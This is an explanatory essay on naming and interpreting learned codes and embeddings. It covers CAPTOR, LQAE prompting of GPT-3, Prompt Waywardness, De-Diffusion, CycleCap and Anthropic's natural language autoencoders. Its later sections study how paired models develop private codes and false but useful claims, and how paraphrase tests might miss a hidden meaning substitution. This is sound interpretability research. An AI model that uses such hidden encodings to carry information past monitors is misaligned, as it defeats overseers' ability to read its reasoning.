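With the same input size and no refinement of the outlines, Talk2DINO and CAPTOR performed equally well on COCO and VOC. That is impressive for CAPTOR, which only counts, but both tests leave out the background and patches where no single object dominates. On whole COCO images, CAPTOR tended to label snow "skis" and water "surfboard".

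These mistakes arise because objects that occur together in captions are hard to separate by counting. CAPTOR labelled 60% of cup patches "dining table" and 55% of microwave patches "oven". Yoshai and Shaked tried estimating all terms jointly. If a code covers 30% of every picture with a dining table and 2% of every other picture, "bottle" gets a high score when counted alone, because bottles usually stand on tables. A joint estimate attributes the extra coverage to "dining table". Joint estimation improved the results on VOC but slightly lowered the overall score on COCO.

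For pathology, Yoshai and Shaked built CAPTOR, which names its codes by counting terms in the captions of 32,463 figures. On breast tissue from 62 patients whose slides they had not used to choose settings, CAPTOR scored 0.497. The best rival that used the text encoder of CONCH, a pathology model trained on captioned images, scored 0.337. But naming CAPTOR's codes with CONCH's text encoder worked equally well (0.495), so the advantage came from the codes and the smoothing, not from the counting. Counting also works with image encoders that have no paired text encoder. With UNI, which learned from slides alone, CAPTOR scored 0.456, compared with 0.324 for CONCH's text encoder on the same grid. With Phikon, another such encoder, it scored 0.299, which is not clearly different from 0.324.

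On lung tissue, CAPTOR with CONCH did worse than the text encoder (0.325 against 0.384). It labelled 48% of the stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour, as "tumor". The codes separated the two tissues fairly well, but pathologists' captions often call the whole lesion a tumour, including the stroma. The code took on that broader meaning, which was wrong for this purpose.

CAPTOR leaves the codes unchanged, so naming them doesn't make reconstruction worse. But these tests used encoders whose embeddings already group patches by content, and CAPTOR has no decoder to turn the codes back into pictures. The same counting could be tried on LQAE's tokens or the codes of *Apertus 1.5*. It might yield fewer names, because a code for a soft edge or a certain shade of brown may not correspond to any word used in captions.

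Even with a suitable encoder, giving each code a single name can mislead readers. Yoshai and Shaked took the code that best matched each of twelve tissue terms and tested whether it picked out the right tissue in images of the colon and rectum. They measured how often an image of the right tissue contained more of the code than an image of another tissue, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.999 for "lymphocyte" and 0.997 for "adipose" (fat), but only 0.645 for "tumor", 0.504 for "epithelium" and 0.451 for "mucin". Using each term's scores for all the codes raised the average from 0.787 to 0.902, so the information that identifies a tissue is often spread over several codes.

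## Prompting a language model with tokens people cannot read

A language model might be able to use a code that people can't read. Liu and colleagues tested this with LQAE by giving GPT-3 a prompt with the strings for a few pictures, each followed by the correct label, and then the string for a new picture, which GPT-3 had to label. This relies on in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A correct answer could mean that GPT-3 learned from the examples which strings go with which label. It could also mean that the string describes the picture in words GPT-3 can interpret, which would be much more useful to a human reader.

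### A prompt with two labelled pictures

Suppose every picture shows either a golden retriever or a school bus. This example uses invented strings of four tokens each, while the real ones have 256.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Guess the name of the image from golden retriever or school bus |
| Labelled picture of a dog | Nicholson Booth Robinson Davis. This is golden retriever |
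| Labelled picture of a bus | Kosovo Chrysler Jarrett Trinidad. This is school bus |
| New picture | Chrysler Jarrett Holdings Kosovo. This is |

GPT-3 should continue with "school bus". Guessing between the two labels would be right half of the time, but GPT-3 can do worse because it is free to write neither label, for instance by adding more surnames.

The pictures came from mini-ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet pictures for tests with few examples. The labels were ImageNet's own category names, as in the preprint's example "this is a fruit bat". Liu and colleagues ran the test with two and with five categories, where guessing between the labels would be right 50% and 20% of the time.

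| Labelled examples per category | Two categories | Five categories |
|---|---|---|
| One, without the instruction | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| One | 35.2% | 15.7% |
| Three | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| Five | 69.8% | 36.5% |
| One, shown twice | 68.5% | 31.9% |
| One, shown four times | 68.7% | 36.4% |
| One, shown six times | 65.9% | 45.9% |
| Average of the seven settings | 53.97% | 29.04% |

GPT-3 did worse than guessing with one example per category, but much better than guessing with three or five. The strings must therefore carry some information about the pictures, because GPT-3 could not beat 50% on average if it ignored the new picture's string.

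The scores for repeated examples suggest that information about the pictures only partly explains the results. Showing the same example twice raised accuracy with two categories from 35.2% to 68.5%, slightly more than adding two new examples did. A repeated example contains no new information about which strings go with which label, so it probably helps by getting GPT-3 to answer with one of the labels at all. The instruction has a similar effect, since accuracy without it was close to zero.

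With five categories, showing one example six times even worked better than showing five different examples (45.9% versus 36.5%). The longest prompts, with five examples from each of five categories plus the new picture, would contain 26 strings, or about 6,700 tokens. The version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues used could process only about 4,000, and they don't explain whether they shortened the strings.

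### Comparisons with other systems

All the scores in the next table are averages over the same seven settings.

| System | Two categories | Five categories |
|---|---|---|
| LQAE with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 53.97% | 29.04% |
| LQAE with GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 46.55% | 22.80% |
| LQAE with GPT-3 (1.3 billion) | 23.85% | 14.70% |
| First 75% of each LQAE string | 50.56% | 20.85% |
| First 50% of each LQAE string | 21.00% | 5.56% |
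| First 25% of each LQAE string | 15.45% | 1.45% |
| Frozen | 51.3% | 26.26% |
| Linear classifier on MAE's features | 11.71% | 2.6% |
| Untrained LQAE | 10.74% | 1.63% |
| Pictures drawn in keyboard characters | 4.59% | 0% |

Frozen is a 2021 system whose image encoder learned from three million captioned pictures. LQAE, which learned without captions, did slightly better, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its larger language model may be part of the reason. With a GPT-3 model close in size to Frozen's language model, which has about six billion parameters, LQAE scored lower than Frozen in both tests.

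LQAE's lead over the linear classifier means very little. With one example from each of two categories, the classifier was right only 8.9% of the time. If it had to choose between those two categories, reversing its answers would make it right 91.1% of the time. Its score also changes with the instruction, which an ordinary classifier would not receive. So this baseline doesn't measure how well someone could separate the pictures using MAE's features and the same labelled examples.

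Liu and colleagues shortened the strings by keeping only the beginning of each one. Since the tokens are in row order, the first half covers roughly the top half of the picture. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept 75% of the tokens, which they take as a sign that the tokens are partly redundant. This is plausible, but keeping only half lowered the average to 21%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50% even with no information about the picture, so at least part of the drop must come from answers that gave neither label.

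### Do the strings contain language structure?

Liu and colleagues argue that the strings contain "non-arbitrary language structure" that GPT can use. Their main evidence is a control experiment in which they took the codes from an ordinary image autoencoder with its own learned codebook, assigned each code a token from RoBERTa's vocabulary, and prompted GPT-3 with the resulting strings. Accuracy was 3.24% with two categories and zero with five. Since ordinary codes also vary regularly with the picture, Liu and colleagues conclude that this regularity alone can't explain LQAE's results.

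The score doesn't support this conclusion well, because it mixes two quantities:

$$s = v\,a$$

Here $s$ is the accuracy, $v$ the share of answers that give one of the two labels, and $a$ the share of those that are correct. At an accuracy of 3.24%, GPT-3 would have given one of the two labels only about 6.5% of the time if the control strings were useless ($a \approx 0.5$), and 3.24% of the time if they were perfectly informative ($a = 1$). Either way, GPT-3 almost never answered in the required form, so the control can't show whether it could tell the two categories apart.

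Some other low scores are hard to reconcile with the argument. An untrained LQAE averaged 10.74%, more than three times the control's score, even though it had not been trained to make its strings resemble language. LQAE trained with a random RoBERTa averaged only 1.03%, but a linear classifier did far better than chance with that version.

LQAE's strings may still resemble text in a way that helps GPT-3 stay on task. For example, surnames tend to follow surnames in both. But the language loss, which rewards this kind of predictability, didn't help much. Removing it lowered the average score with two categories from 53.97% to 52.45%, while raising its weight from 0.001 to 1 lowered the average to 40.45%. If GPT-3 depended on language structure, one would expect a higher weight to raise the score.

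A better control would replace each of LQAE's tokens with the same substitute throughout, so that every "Nicholson" became "tobacco" and every "Booth" became "Iran". This would keep the information and the repetitions but destroy any resemblance to language. The scoring should also separate wrong labels from answers that aren't labels. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) does this by leaving out unparseable answers, so 25 right, one wrong and four unparseable answers count as 25 out of 26. That rule would make LQAE and its control easier to compare, although researchers would also need to report how many answers they left out.

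### Learning a rule without reading

In the sample prompt, the new string shares "Kosovo", "Chrysler" and "Jarrett" with the string for the bus, and no tokens with the string for the dog. A program that counted shared tokens would choose "school bus" without using the words' meanings. GPT-3 may do something similar, and Liu and colleagues don't report how well this counting would work on the real strings.

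Other experiments suggest that language models can find patterns in meaningless symbols. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (2023) tests them on sequences of numbers and arbitrary tokens, and attributes their success to in-context learning. But *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* finds that in randomly generated artificial languages, simple rules based on the last few symbols tend to predict the next symbol better than language models, including GPT-5.

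Certain changes to the prompt would help distinguish a model that has learned a rule from one that can interpret the string.

| Change to the prompt | Expected if the model learned a rule | Expected if the words describe the picture |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | Accuracy falls to guessing | Accuracy stays above guessing |
| Random labels on the examples | Accuracy falls to guessing | Accuracy falls only a little |
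| Tokens consistently replaced with others | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls sharply |
| New picture from an unlisted category | The model gives one of the listed labels | The model can name the new category |

There is good evidence about the second change for ordinary text. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested many researchers' assumption that a language model needed correct labels in its prompt to learn a task. It used 26 datasets, for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by an average of only 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Taking the example inputs from unrelated text usually lowered performance by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points for some models.

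Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mostly show the model what kind of input to expect, which labels are available and how to format the answer. The model has already learned from its training text that a glowing review goes with the word "positive". In their experiments, the model chose from a fixed list of labels, so answers in the wrong form couldn't affect the results.

Liu and colleagues cite this work by Min and colleagues to explain why GPT-3 can use strings that people can't interpret. Format would explain why repeating an example helped so much, but it can't explain how GPT-3 did better than chance. Nothing in GPT-3's training text connects a run of surnames with golden retrievers, so unless the strings contain words that describe the dog, the labels in the prompt are the only source of that connection. Min and colleagues warn that in-context learning may fail when the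 model hasn't already learned how inputs and labels are related, and that artificial tasks may depend more on correct labels.

Liu and colleagues don't report a test with random labels, but they did test GPT-3 without examples on questions about pictures, such as what colour a car is. Using LQAE's strings, GPT-3 got 0.0% right with no examples and 12.8% with five, compared with 3.7% and 10.5% for Frozen. (They report an average of 8.8% for LQAE over four settings, but the four scores average 8.3%, against 8.0% for Frozen.) The zero is hard to interpret, because even someone who ignored the picture and always answered "red" would sometimes be right about cars, but it provides no evidence that GPT-3 could read the strings.

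The simplest explanation of all these results is that GPT-3 learned a rule from the labelled strings. Such a rule is useful for classification, but it covers only the categories in the prompt. It also wouldn't help a person tell whether the dog is on grass or a sofa.

### When the nearest words describe another task

A language model can also work well with embeddings whose nearest words are readable but false. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) using continuous prompts, which are lists of embeddings trained to make a frozen language model perform a task. Researchers often interpret such a prompt by replacing each embedding with the nearest word, much as LQAE does with image embeddings.

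Khashabi and colleagues deliberately trained prompts whose nearest words formed a text of their choice. Their loss was

$$\ell'(p) = \ell(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{dist}(p,t)$$

where $\ell(p)$ measures how badly the model does the task with prompt $p$, and $\mathrm{dist}(p,t)$ is the distance between the prompt and the embeddings of the chosen text $t$. The weight $\gamma$ was usually 0.01. They used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences, with five classification tasks.

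On four of the five tasks, the nearest words had an overlap score of at least 94% with the chosen text, while accuracy fell by no more than 2% on average. With one prompt, the model classified 89.2% of news articles correctly, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Accuracy fell about as much when the chosen text correctly described the task (1.6% on average) as when it was irrelevant (about 1.5%).

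This works because many different embeddings have the same nearest word. In the invented codebook from earlier, (0.6, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.55) both became "Nicholson". A continuous prompt keeps the exact numbers, and a deep network can produce very different outputs from slightly different numbers. The effect was stronger in larger models. On one task, the accuracy loss shrank from 1.2% for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest.

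LQAE avoids this loophole when its strings go to GPT-3, because GPT-3 receives only the words and not the original embeddings. But the finding is relevant to systems that pass image embeddings to a language model and then list the nearest words as an explanation. Those words could form a fluent sentence about a river while the model uses the embeddings to answer correctly that the picture shows a dog.

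Khashabi and colleagues also warn against trying to solve this by rewarding both usefulness and readability, because training can satisfy both with readable text that has nothing to do with the task. For an image code, training would also have to reward words that are true of the picture.

### Strings that language models can translate back

Some strings do seem to carry ordinary meanings that language models recover better than people. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, started with normal sentences and searched for garbled strings that models could translate back. If $S$ is the original sentence, the search looks for the string

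$$S' = \arg\max_x \sum_{M}\sum_t \log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

where $P_M(S\mid x,t)$ is the probability that model $M$ produces the original sentence when it receives string $x$ and task instruction $t$, such as a request to translate. The search begins with the shuffled words of the sentence and some added exclamation marks, then repeatedly tries changes to single tokens.

Duan and colleagues tested whether other models could use the strings by asking questions about them in normal English. One set of texts was about things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory. Another consisted of 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search.

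| Version of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

The models received no labelled examples of garbled strings, so they couldn't have learned a rule from the prompt and must have recovered some of the original meaning. In that sense they could read the strings, but nobody has shown that a model can read LQAE's strings in the same way.

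People can partly read these strings too. The string for one problem about starfish still contains "starfish", "seastar", "arms" and "14" among fragments of computer code. Duan and colleagues found that the models filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest, and a patient person could probably do some of that. But an LQAE string is made from a photo, so there is no original sentence whose words could remain in it.

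Their method of checking could still be useful for image codes. They know what each string should mean, compare the string with a shuffled version, and ask questions that a model can't answer without the text. For LQAE, researchers could have a language model describe a picture from its string alone and compare the description with the photo. They would also need to test the model with another picture's string, because a general description such as "an animal outdoors" will fit many ImageNet photos by chance.

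Language models can also label individual codes if they are given examples of the images in which each code occurs. A label can be readable and still describe poorly what a code responds to, so the usual test is whether someone who knows only the label can predict the code for new images. In Chiaburu and colleagues' automated version of this test, predictions based on a language model's explanations matched the real scores rather poorly.

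### Putting readable descriptions in the prompt

A system can look up ordinary sentences and prompt a language model with those instead of an unreadable string. Balestriero and LeCun (November 2026) introduced one such method, Platonic Reasoning. They tested it on several types of data, including photographs and recordings of brain activity during sleep, but it worked best on physical simulations, such as those of hot fluid rising in convection cells.

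The method needs an encoder that has learned from simulations without text, a collection of descriptions, and a text encoder. It then works as follows:

1. Ten simulations with their correct descriptions determine a linear map from simulation embeddings to text embeddings.
2. The system applies the map to the embedding of a new simulation and looks up the five descriptions with the closest embeddings.
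3. It gives these descriptions, in order of closeness, to a language model together with a question about the simulation.

The map $W$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\|t_i-W g_i\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

where $g_i$ is the embedding of simulation $i$ and $t_i$ that of its description. Many maps would fit ten pairs perfectly. The second term favours maps with small numbers, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly.

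Balestriero and LeCun compared this with two vision-language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which accept both images and text. They fine-tuned both models on questions about the same ten simulations. The test had five questions about each of 595 simulations, and two language models graded the answers. The table shows the average grade on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Platonic Reasoning with gpt-oss-120b | 66.2 |
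| Best fine-tuned vision-language model | 51.3 |
| Balestriero and LeCun's text-trained answering model, without any input from the simulation | 51.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b with five random descriptions | 36.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b with five random descriptions of the right physical system | 77.3 |

The drop from 66.2 to 36.4 with random descriptions is good evidence that the retrieved text contributes real information. The lead over the vision-language models is less impressive than it looks, because their best score was no higher than that of a model that had learned from text about simulations and received only the question. The two approaches also used different language models. When Qwen3.8-27B received the retrieved descriptions in its prompt, it scored 56.1, compared with 48.5 when Balestriero and LeCun fine-tuned it to use images of the simulation. For Gemma-4-31B, the scores were 53.7 and 51.3.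 So retrieval still did better than fine-tuning with the same model, but much of the 15-point lead came from using gpt-oss-120b.

"Ten pairs" also understates the labelled data used. Balestriero and LeCun used a few hundred further pairs to choose the settings and training texts for their text encoder. They didn't train any network on these pairs, but someone with only ten pairs could not have made the choices in the same way. For the simulations, the choice of training texts probably mattered little, because an existing text encoder scored slightly higher than theirs (69.0).

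The task was easier than the open questions suggest. The collection's 21,000 descriptions were written from templates and included only 1,266 different texts, and the task mostly required recognising which of seven physical systems a simulation belonged to. With three random choices of ten pairs, the closest description named the right system for 63%, 84% and 88% of simulations, compared with 14% by chance. With 100 pairs, it named the right system for all of them. Choosing ten pairs that covered all seven systems raised the average grade to 75.9.

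The average grade was 76.3 when the closest description named the right system, about the same as with random descriptions of that system, but only 29.6 when it named the wrong one. Given only the questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 37.1 on the whole test, so giving it a wrong description may well be worse than giving no description.

The grading also has weaknesses. gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions and reference answers, answered the questions, and served as one of the two judges. The other judge ranked the methods in the same order, but it used the same references, which often leave out details such as a fluid's viscosity. A fluent answer about the right system could therefore get a high grade even if its details were wrong. The check of whether the closest description names the right system is more reliable because it compares the text with the simulation's own description, without a judge.

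Unlike an LQAE string, the retrieved descriptions can be read by a person and compared with the simulation. But they can also be wrong. In a test on mass spectra, which chemists use to identify molecules, the embeddings of the spectra barely matched those of the text, and the system retrieved descriptions of the wrong molecules. With these descriptions, gpt-oss-120b scored 46.5, compared with 53.6 with random descriptions and 57.0 with the question alone.

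## Training text descriptions by reconstruction while keeping them readable

A system that looks up existing descriptions can only use sentences that somebody has already written. Alternatively, one model can write a new text about each input, and a second model can rebuild the input from that text alone. LQAE does roughly this with pictures, but its encoder and decoder learn together and end up with a code that people can't read. Later systems still train by reconstruction but start from models that already connect words with their ordinary meanings.

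### A decoder that cannot change

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, used a finished text-to-image model as the decoder and kept it frozen. This was a diffusion model, which learns from captioned images to remove noise from a picture with the caption's help. De-Diffusion trains only the encoder, which writes 75 tokens for each picture. The loss is the decoder's usual one:

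$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|v_t-D(x_t,t,E(x))\|^2$$

Here $E(x)$ is the text for picture $x$, and $x_t$ is the picture with noise $\epsilon$ added in an amount set by $t$. The decoder $D$ has to predict $v_t$, a mixture of the picture and the noise. Its prediction is more accurate when the text fits the picture.

Relabelling the tokens now raises the loss, because the decoder can't adjust to the new labels. If the encoder writes "river" for a dog, the decoder cleans up the picture as if it showed a river.

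During training, De-Diffusion's encoder passes on a weighted mixture of words, because choosing a single word each time would block the corrections from the decoder, as the lookup does in LQAE. The weight gradually concentrates on fewer words. If "dog" scores one point higher than "cat" and these are the only two candidates, "dog" gets about 62% of the weight at the start of training and 97% at the end, ignoring the random noise that the method adds.

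The encoder was trained on web images without their texts. For an image of a dog asleep in a street, it produces text that includes "white creamy labrador retriever lying lying resting" and mentions a blue bicycle, an umbrella and blurry buildings. Wei and colleagues call this a "scrambled caption". The text is clumsy and contains fragments such as "landsapiccinemageneric", but it is readable in the sense used here.

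To measure how well the text describes pictures, they gave it to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model not used in training, and compared the resulting pictures with the originals. They also had PaLM 2 classify pictures from their texts, given one labelled example from each of five categories.

| Text | FID of redrawn pictures (lower is better) | Accuracy with five categories |
|---|---|---|
| De-Diffusion, 75 tokens | 6.43 | 97.0% |
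| De-Diffusion, 5 tokens | 9.19 | 97.8% |
| De-Diffusion, image network trained from scratch | 11.0 | 72.2% |
| Longest of five human captions | 8.08 | – |
| SPAE | – | 67.0% |

A table in the *Supplementary Materials for De-Diffusion* (2024) lists the first FID score as 6.63, which is better than the score for human captions, but FID doesn't test individual pictures. De-Diffusion normally starts from CoCa, an image network trained on captioned images. Without that pretraining (third row), its accuracy is only about five points higher than SPAE's, so the frozen decoder accounts for less of the accuracy than the 97% suggests.

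Wei and colleagues say that the texts LQAE and SPAE produce tend to become a "cipher code" that only the decoder trained alongside them can interpret. This is less true of SPAE's upper layers, whose words CLIP helps to choose. Stable Diffusion and PaLM 2 can use De-Diffusion's text, which is good evidence that its words have more or less their usual meanings, although none of these tests involved human readers.

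The text is not always true. One sample describes a train and names both Pretoria and Namibia, but Pretoria is in South Africa. Another describes a man carrying a teddy bear and names both Tallinn and Salzburg. Neither photo can have been taken in both places. The place names may still help the decoder reproduce the buildings or the light, and the loss doesn't penalise a false claim that leads to the right picture. A false claim about something visible, such as a red car that isn't there, is more likely to raise the loss because the decoder may draw it.

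### Rewarding captions for the pictures they produce

The same loop can improve a model that already writes good captions. Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, have a vision-language model write eight captions for an image. A frozen text-to-image model draws a picture from each, and the reward $R_i$ for caption $i$ is the similarity between its picture and the original. Training compares the captions with one another:

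$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the eight rewards and $s_R$ their standard deviation. Captions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. This procedure, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no human captions, and CycleCap used about 83,000 COCO photos without theirs.

A second term, $\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Here $\pi$ is the probabilities the current model assigns to captions for an image, $\pi_0$ is the original model's probabilities for the same image, and $\beta$ is 0.04.

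Unlike LQAE's language loss, this penalty takes the image into account. Suppose half the photos show dogs and half show rivers, and the original model writes the right word with probability 0.999. If the new model swaps the two words, a language loss stays the same, but the divergence from the original model rises from zero to about 6.9 for every photo.

After training, the largest of the four models tested, which has seven billion parameters, improved from 74.2 to 76.4 on CapsBench. In this test, a language model answers yes-or-no questions about an image using only the caption. The trained model also improved from 3.85 to 4.02 on MMHal, which tests for false statements and is scored from 0 to 6. These gains are modest, and MMHal has only 96 images.

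The measure of similarity matters a great deal. The next table is for a model with two billion parameters.

| Similarity measure in the reward | CapsBench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|
| No training with the reward | 69.70 | 3.63 |
| LPIPS | 64.05 | 3.49 |
| CLIP | 71.16 | 3.94 |
| DreamSim | 72.11 | 3.71 |

A reward based on LPIPS, which mainly compares visual structure, made the captions worse on both tests. Evidently, a caption can become better at reproducing a picture's layout while becoming less informative to a reader. A reward based on CLIP gave the best score for avoiding false statements, but it uses information from captions.

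Two systems from 2025 used reconstructions to produce training examples. CyclePref ranked captions from 11 models by how well an image generator could rebuild the picture from them. RICO had GPT-4o compare each picture with its reconstruction and revise the caption. When Krestenitis and colleagues compared both with CycleCap on the same model, CycleCap did best on all four of their benchmarks. *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses reconstruction only to score captions.

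### How words change meaning during joint training

De-Diffusion and CycleCap both freeze the model that reads the text. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) instead trained the writer and the reader together. They linked a French-to-English translation program to an English-to-German one, after both had learned ordinary translation, and rewarded the first when the second produced the right German. The reward did not require the message between them to remain English.

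BLEU, the score in the table, measures the overlap in words and phrases with a human translation.

| Training | English message | German result |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Plus a reward for matching an image | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Plus a reward for plausible English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Plus both rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

With the first reward alone, the German improved while the English became incoherent. One English message reads "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeats "table" several times. It never includes the word "man", but the German correctly mentions an old man.

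Some words also acquired new meanings. In one run, the first program wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where a human translator had used "child", and the second program translated "punk" as the German word for "child". None of the training data connected the two words in this way. LQAE had the same relabelling problem, but these programs had started out with the correct meanings.

Rewarding plausible English reversed most of the decline, but it didn't fully preserve meaning. Lee and colleagues still found some swapped words, and the messages contained far too many quotation marks, which are common in the texts that the language model had learned from. They found no swapped words when they also rewarded messages for matching an image of the scene. The program that judged this match had learned from captioned photos, so this improvement depended on captions. In this experiment, the German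 translations were also best with both rewards.

### Describing a language model's activations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the same principle to a language model's activations, which people can't look at the way they can look at an image. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at each token as it processes text. The researchers wanted to describe these lists in English.

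A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length one, $z$ is the description that the verbalizer $V$ writes, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

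$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

with $\bar h$ the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor had an error of 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that "nothing in this objective constrains" the description to be readable. Both parts keep learning throughout training, so they could develop a private code like the one with "punk". Starting from an ordinary language model isn't enough to prevent this. It has never received an activation in place of a word, so its first descriptions are nonsense. In early experiments without further preparation, some runs produced garbled text even though the FVE rose.

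The researchers therefore added a warm-up. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a language model would need to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to compute the activation from the summary. After the warm-up, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

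In the main phase, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies that starting point as the verbalizer after the warm-up. By the end of training, the FVE was 0.6 to 0.8, and the descriptions were still in English and in the style of Claude's summaries.

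The warm-up gives the verbalizer paired examples of activations and English text, although no one has to label the activations by hand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes the descriptions' readability to the combination of the warm-up and the drift penalty. The early garbled runs are direct evidence that the warm-up helps, but it is less clear how much the penalty adds.

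### Rewriting the text to look for hidden information

Readable text could still contain a hidden code, for instance in the choice of synonyms or paragraph order. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the descriptions rewritten before the reconstructor received them. If the information is in what the sentences mean, a rewrite that preserves the meaning should hardly affect the reconstruction.

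Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and these drops didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially. But these two edits delete information as well as changing its form, so the larger drops don't clearly indicate a code.

The paraphrase and translation tests are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one that substitutes one meaning for another. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "river" whenever an activation was about dogs. A paraphrase might change this to "stream", and a French translation to "rivière". The reconstructor is itself a language model, so it could well treat both words like "river" and still return the activation for dogs.

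An experiment on rhyme shows that the reconstructor responds to some words as expected. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a hungry animal, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it was going to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and computed how this changed the reconstructed activation. When they added that change to Claude's real activation, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half of the time.

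Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for codes in a setting where the truth is known exactly. Small models processed texts generated from templates, and an NLA had to state facts such as who or what filled each slot. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false claims, because the NLA's two parts had learned to use the words in a way only they shared.

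Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never been trained on the verbalizer's outputs revealed these codes. The share of claims in the coded slots that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims still affected it. This test is stricter than paraphrasing, and training a second decoder on other texts would allow the same test on an image code.

The evidence from real NLAs is mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises an experiment by Anurin in which descriptions from one model's verbalizer still worked with another model's reconstructor. The switch worsened reconstruction by an amount equal to roughly 20–60% of the improvement from the main training phase. Some of that loss could come from private conventions, and some from differences between the models.

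### Readable descriptions with false claims

The writing in Anthropic's NLAs got steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find this unsurprising, since they didn't reward good writing. Informal experiments suggest that part of the decline came from using the logarithm of the error in the reward. Without the logarithm, training was slower, but the text was clearer at the same FVE.

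Many of the claims were false, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of the text were true, compared with 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

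Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects both increased during training as reconstruction improved. Unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points, so most of the problem already existed after the warm-up. They count a claim as unsupported if the text neither states nor implies it, which probably includes some reasonable guesses about what comes next. Their rates are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

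Reconstruction training can leave false claims in a description because a claim the reconstructor doesn't use has no effect except to take up space. Deleting true claims from Anthropic's descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. In one of the open models, Dingeto detected an effect on reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The test misses many real effects, so 2% is a lower bound. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that it relies much more on the general subject than on particular facts.

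A false claim can also help the reconstructor. One text in Lek and colleagues' study says that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two look a little like "Grizzell" and may contain clues to its spelling. A person reading the description learns that the text is about somebody's real name but gets the wrong name.

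The reward also misses some true information. For activations and reconstructions of length one, the smallest possible average loss for a given description is

$$2-2\,\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that the description fits. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but east and west average to zero, so the loss is 2, the same as with no description.

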